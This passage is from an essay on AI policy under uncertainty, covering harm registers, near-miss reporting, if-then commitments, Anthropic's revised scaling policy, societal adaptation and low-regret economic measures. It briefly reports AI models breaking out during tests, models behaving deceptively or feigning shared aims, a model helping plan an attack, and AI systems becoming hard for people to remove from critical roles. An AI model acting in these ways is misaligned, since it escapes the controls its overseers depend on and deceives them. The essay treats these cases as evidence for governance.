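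Someone still has to decide what a harm register should count. CSET defines AI harm as actual or potential harm directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. This definition clearly covers a chatbot telling a patient to take a dangerous dose, but it probably excludes a firm's decision not to hire a graduate, so outsiders also need employment surveys to track effects on hiring.

The totals can also mislead. If reported incidents double, AI may have become more dangerous, but it may also be that twice as many people are using it or that more people have learned where to send reports. Counting newspaper stories instead doesn't solve the problem. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, treats media reports as a possible early warning but not a full measure of harm, because coverage varies a lot between subjects and over time.

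The main burdens are the time companies spend on reports and the salaries of people able to check them. Companies may also hide mistakes for fear of lawsuits. Aviation has partly addressed the fear of reporting mistakes. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it promptly.

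Tracking is least useful for a disaster that must not happen even once, though near misses help. The break-ins by Anthropic's models did limited damage but showed that a test could go wrong in a way its designers had not expected.

### Reacting quickly

In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, a chartered engineer who blogs as prof serious (2026) opposes rules based on speculative harms. The essay complains that a "performance of concern" about AI is displacing the practical work of finding out what AI does. It instead proposes an observatory with access to data on how people use AI and reports of accidents and near misses, and with enough technical staff to interpret them. The observatory could take its findings directly to authorities with the power to quickly order changes to a system or restrict a particular use.

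Most of this work has to be done in advance. A legislature has to give the observatory the right to demand data. Somebody has to hire engineers whom AI companies also want, and decide which authority can restrict a product and how fast. Congress's old Office of Technology Assessment took years to reach full strength, even though it had no powers over anyone. A government that wants to be able to react within weeks in 2029 probably has to start preparing now.

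The essay also allows action before anyone gets hurt, as long as tests or near misses provide evidence. It therefore rules out less early action than its opposition to "speculative harms" suggests. For example, an official who saw a model help a tester plan an attack could act without waiting for a real attack.

Staff kept ready to react quickly are expensive in quiet years, when they have little to react to and may start looking for things to regulate. Even a fast reaction can come too late. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive compared legislators to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello (Amodei, 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential*). He wrote that his company and other safety advocates had mostly asked for measures that keep options open, prepare a fast reaction or provide information, and that these "are not enough". He expects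 extremely powerful AI within a year or two if current trends continue, but his company sells AI, so outsiders should not simply adopt his timetable. Even if AI develops more slowly, an observatory can't recall a model after it has been released for anyone to download.

### If-then commitments

One way to react faster is to choose the response beforehand. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Karnofsky (2024) described commitments that require a company to have certain safeguards in place if its AI model has a certain ability, and to delay releasing the model if necessary. A company might promise, for example, not to release a model that can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon until skilled testers have tried and failed to get that help from it.

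People who disagree about the future can still agree on an if-then commitment. As the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains, they only need to agree on what to do if certain situations arise, not on whether major risks are imminent. Someone who thinks the ability that would trigger the commitment will never appear can sign because they expect never to have to act on it.

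Governments can make such commitments too. In 2024, Transformer reported on a proposed blueprint matching possible conditions, such as a specific ability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), the economists Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner suggest that Congress could pass a law that automatically starts help for displaced workers if unemployment stays above a set level.

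That example also shows how easily people can choose the wrong sign. A slowdown in hiring barely moves the unemployment rate, so the help might never start. A second trigger based on the employment of recent graduates might catch the slowdown, but it would also go off in some ordinary recessions. Such a false alarm might be acceptable, since unemployed graduates need help in a recession anyway.

### What happened to the companies' promises?

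Anthropic published the first company framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out the safeguards required at each level of AI ability and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

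In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version, saying it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported that the commitment to pause was gone. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's reason was that it no longer thought stopping while its rivals carried on would make the world safer. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, argued for the change. He now considers the strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

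Anthropic's reasoning may be right, since the public could end up worse off if one careful developer stops and three careless ones continue. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled employees saying that the policy might change as they learned more, but never that it depended on other companies adopting their own. A company has the most to lose by keeping a promise to stop when the dangerous ability is close, which is also when outsiders need the company to keep it.

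The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes regular risk reports, outside review and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Outsiders therefore get some new information, though they no longer have the earlier promise. METR's reviews suggest that the information is valuable, but METR can't stop a release.

Another weakness is that people get used to the signs. The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines promises somebody might have written in 2020, such as to pause if an AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its makers' aims. It argues that models have now done or nearly done everything on its list, so companies should pause. The argument is a little unfair, because its writer chose the signs after seeing them, and someone in 2020 might also have chosen signs that turned out to be harmless. Still, it is a good reason to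 write down the sign, the test for it and the name of the person who decides, before anyone has money at stake in the answer.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes Amodei's December proposal for a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds the next generation of AI, and a 14-day version already running inside Anthropic. A law would also bind Anthropic's competitors, which would remove the main reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge. But as a restriction, it would need much stronger justification than a harm register or a hiring survey.

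### Adapting to abilities that have already spread

Developers' promises matter less once many people can build or copy a model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples of how quickly that can happen. Training GPT-3, an early large language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after Meta released it to researchers on request.

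Bernardi and colleagues therefore ask what society can do, assuming that an AI ability exists and will spread. They trace the path from a harmful use of AI to the first harm and then to the wider damage, and look for ways to interrupt it at each point. Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends emails tailored to particular people to trick them into giving access to a company's computers.

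| What happens | What people can do |
|---|---|
| A criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to staff at an arms manufacturer | **Avoid:** make staff names and contact details harder to find, and make punishment likelier |
| An employee falls for one, and the criminal gets into secret files | **Defend:** train staff, flag suspicious emails, and let only a few people open the files |
| The criminal sells the files to a foreign government, which copies a weapon | **Remedy:** keep false documents among the real ones, and discourage experts from working for that government |

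To prepare in this way, people only need to know that AI can write a good email. They can work out the rest from how offices and criminals already behave, without forecasting which company will build the best model next year. Much of this preparation would also work against criminals who write their own emails.

Most of the preparation falls to outsiders, such as employers, police forces, hospitals and schools. Governments can help by paying for shared defences. US research agencies, for example, have invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI to become good at finding software flaws. Developers can help by releasing new models in stages, so that defenders can use them first.

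Adaptation can fail because nobody acts. Bernardi and colleagues note that governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. AI's harms are often harder to trace than those of cigarettes. An organisation also may not pay for a defence that mostly protects other people.

The case for adapting to harms is weaker for some dangers than for others. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that if AI systems come to make too many important decisions, government agencies could remove harmful systems from critical roles. That works only while people still have the power to remove them. An engineered pandemic might do terrible damage before any remedy arrived. In such cases, preventing dangerous uses of a technology matters far more than recovering from them.

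Bernardi and colleagues offer their measures as examples for brainstorming and do not claim to have shown that they work. Rehearsals are one way to find gaps in preparation. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games run by the research organisation RAND, in which participants dealt with an imagined economic upheaval caused by AI and then identified the capabilities and ready-made plans a government would need. Players can discover, fairly cheaply, that two agencies each expect the other to be in charge. But a game can't show how likely the upheaval is, and participants may simply recommend whatever the designers' scenario emphasised. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani now emphasise resilience, which has much the same aim as adaptation.

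### Policies that make sense in several futures

A low-regret measure is one that would be worth adopting in most of the futures people consider. Finding one takes more foresight than keeping a harm register, because somebody has to work out how the measure would perform in each future, but it doesn't require predicting which future will happen.

Google DeepMind's paper *Economic Policy for AGI* applies this approach to 24 policies on work, welfare and tax. It considers futures ranging from mild disruption while people change jobs to a theoretical endpoint where the economy no longer needs human labour. A shorter essay by two of the company's economists, Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 11 policies on how much power they leave ordinary people, how well they protect welfare, whether they hold up across scenarios and how feasible they are.

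The paper recommends phasing in a "least regret" strategy based on a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy. Under a negative income tax, people who earn little receive money from the tax authority instead of paying it. If the guaranteed income were $12,000 and the government withdrew 50 cents for every dollar earned, a person with no earnings would get $12,000, someone earning $10,000 would get $7,000, and payments would stop once earnings reached $24,000.

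Such a policy might do well across scenarios because the payment depends on income. The government doesn't need to predict which occupations AI will affect or prove that a particular person lost their job because of AI. But the policy would be expensive even if AI had very little effect. If AI replaced most workers, the cost would rise as wage tax revenue fell, so the government would have to find other funding.

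The scoring deserves some caution because it came from an automated evaluation by multiple agents, which can make the same mistakes if they run on similar models. No economy has ever run without human labour, so the agents have no data from one. Their scores may also be biased towards policies that economists have often praised in print. Google DeepMind also has an interest in the result, since a tax on computing power would cost an AI company more than a scheme funded by general taxation. These concerns don't show that the ranking is wrong. Economists outside the industry could check it by scoring the same policies and publishing where they disagree.

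Dynan and colleagues did a similar exercise by hand for the US federal budget, looking 30 years ahead. They did not assign probabilities to their four scenarios. The figures below are changes from the official projections.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income |
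| Inequality grows | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | The top fifth |
| Many jobs disappear for good | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth |

Federal debt keeps rising relative to the economy in all four scenarios. Even if everyone gains, the debt would grow from 101% of annual output in 2026 to about 136% thirty years later, compared with 175% without the extra growth. A government therefore shouldn't promise expensive programmes on the assumption that AI will pay for them.

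They suggest small steps for now. The government could start a modest version of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for American workers who lost their jobs to imports, and expand it if AI displaced many people. It could also begin buying a few shares in companies on the public's behalf, so that more people would benefit if income shifted from workers to owners. The assistance programme would be useful even if AI had little effect, because trade and other technologies will go on displacing workers. Buying shares exposes taxpayers to stock market losses, though a small fund can't lose very much.

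By contrast, paying every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. A country might need that in the last scenario, but it would be an enormous waste in the first. The case for cheaper schemes is stronger. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* sets out the details and costs of one for workers displaced by AI. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses is no excuse for failing to pass measures that would help workers today.

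Dynan and colleagues did not estimate what their small programmes would cost if the worst never happened, and say only that the costs "might not be large". So calling the programmes low-regret is still partly a guess. The researchers accept that a government can target its help better if it waits. But they cite the surge of Chinese imports into the United States, when much of the policy debate came only after the damage to workers had become deeply entrenched.

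### Do early rules harden around mistakes?

The main objection to early rules and institutions is that they can outlast the guesses behind them. *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* warns that a well-publicised fear can become a fixed rule before anyone understands how the harm would happen. The rule may then prevent the experiments that would have shown it was mistaken. Engineers also design products around rules, and a legislature can repeal a rule more easily than an industry can undo ten years of designs.

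Early rules can also protect big companies, because start-ups find it harder to afford compliance. In the trade press article *AI Has a Frankenstein Dilemma*, Webster (2026) asks why AI's creators want Washington to write rules for their laboratories and why their plan benefits the frontrunners.

The best evidence for this worry comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union privacy law that took effect in May 2018. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for tasks such as advertising and counting visitors. Within a week, the websites had cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the change had faded by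 the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising. Rebecca Janssen and other economists found that the law drove out about a third of the apps in Google's app store and halved the arrival of new ones.

These large effects support the claim that a well-meant rule can help the companies it was partly aimed at. They don't show that the law was a mistake, because the figures leave out what people gained in privacy, and some of the lost apps may have depended on collecting data their users would rather have kept private. The GDPR is also a poor example of acting too early. Companies had been collecting personal data online for about two decades, so the harm came from the burden of compliance rather than from a wrong guess about an unknown technology. A hiring survey or a retraining scheme puts very little of that burden on a start-up, though mandatory incident reports impose some.

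One remedy is to give a rule an expiry date, so that it ends unless legislators vote to keep it. The deadline doesn't always make them reconsider. In 2001 the US Congress passed the Patriot Act and set 16 of its surveillance powers to expire after four years, then made 14 permanent in 2006. Expiry dates can also end something that people still want. In October 2025, a US law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed for about six weeks during a government shutdown. Expiry dates therefore suit restrictions better than preparation. Developers may be glad to know that a ban will end in three years, but an observatory that might close that soon may struggle to hire good engineers.

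A gentler option is to schedule reviews. Xavier proposes that public bodies re-examine their AI rules every three or six months, taking account of accidents, near misses and changes to the models, though he has not tested the scheme. Under the GDPR, the European Commission must report on the law only every four years. It did so in 2020 and 2024, but didn't propose amending the law's text until 2025. A review is more likely to matter if it has automatic consequences. For instance, a reporting requirement could lapse for small companies unless the regulator shows that their reports have been useful.

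Doing nothing can also make mistakes more difficult to correct. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, borrow the programming term "technical debt", which describes hasty fixes that make every later change harder. They argue that the US government has built up a similar debt by applying old laws, written for other industries, to new technologies. It never dealt with the problems in search engines, app stores and cloud computing, and the same large companies now control much of what AI depends on. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency.

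History makes it hard to assume that a market without early rules will stay open to newcomers, though a new agency could also become an institution that nobody can reform. Dynan and colleagues raise a related problem with waiting. If AI's gains go mainly to a small group of owners, those owners may have enough political power to block a response by the time economists are sure the gains are concentrated.

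David Collingridge's advice to keep machines correctable also applies to rules. If a harm register uses the wrong categories, its staff can change the form, although older figures become harder to compare. A licensing system based on a wrong assumption about which designs are safe can be harder to correct, because it may keep out the companies that could have shown the assumption was wrong.
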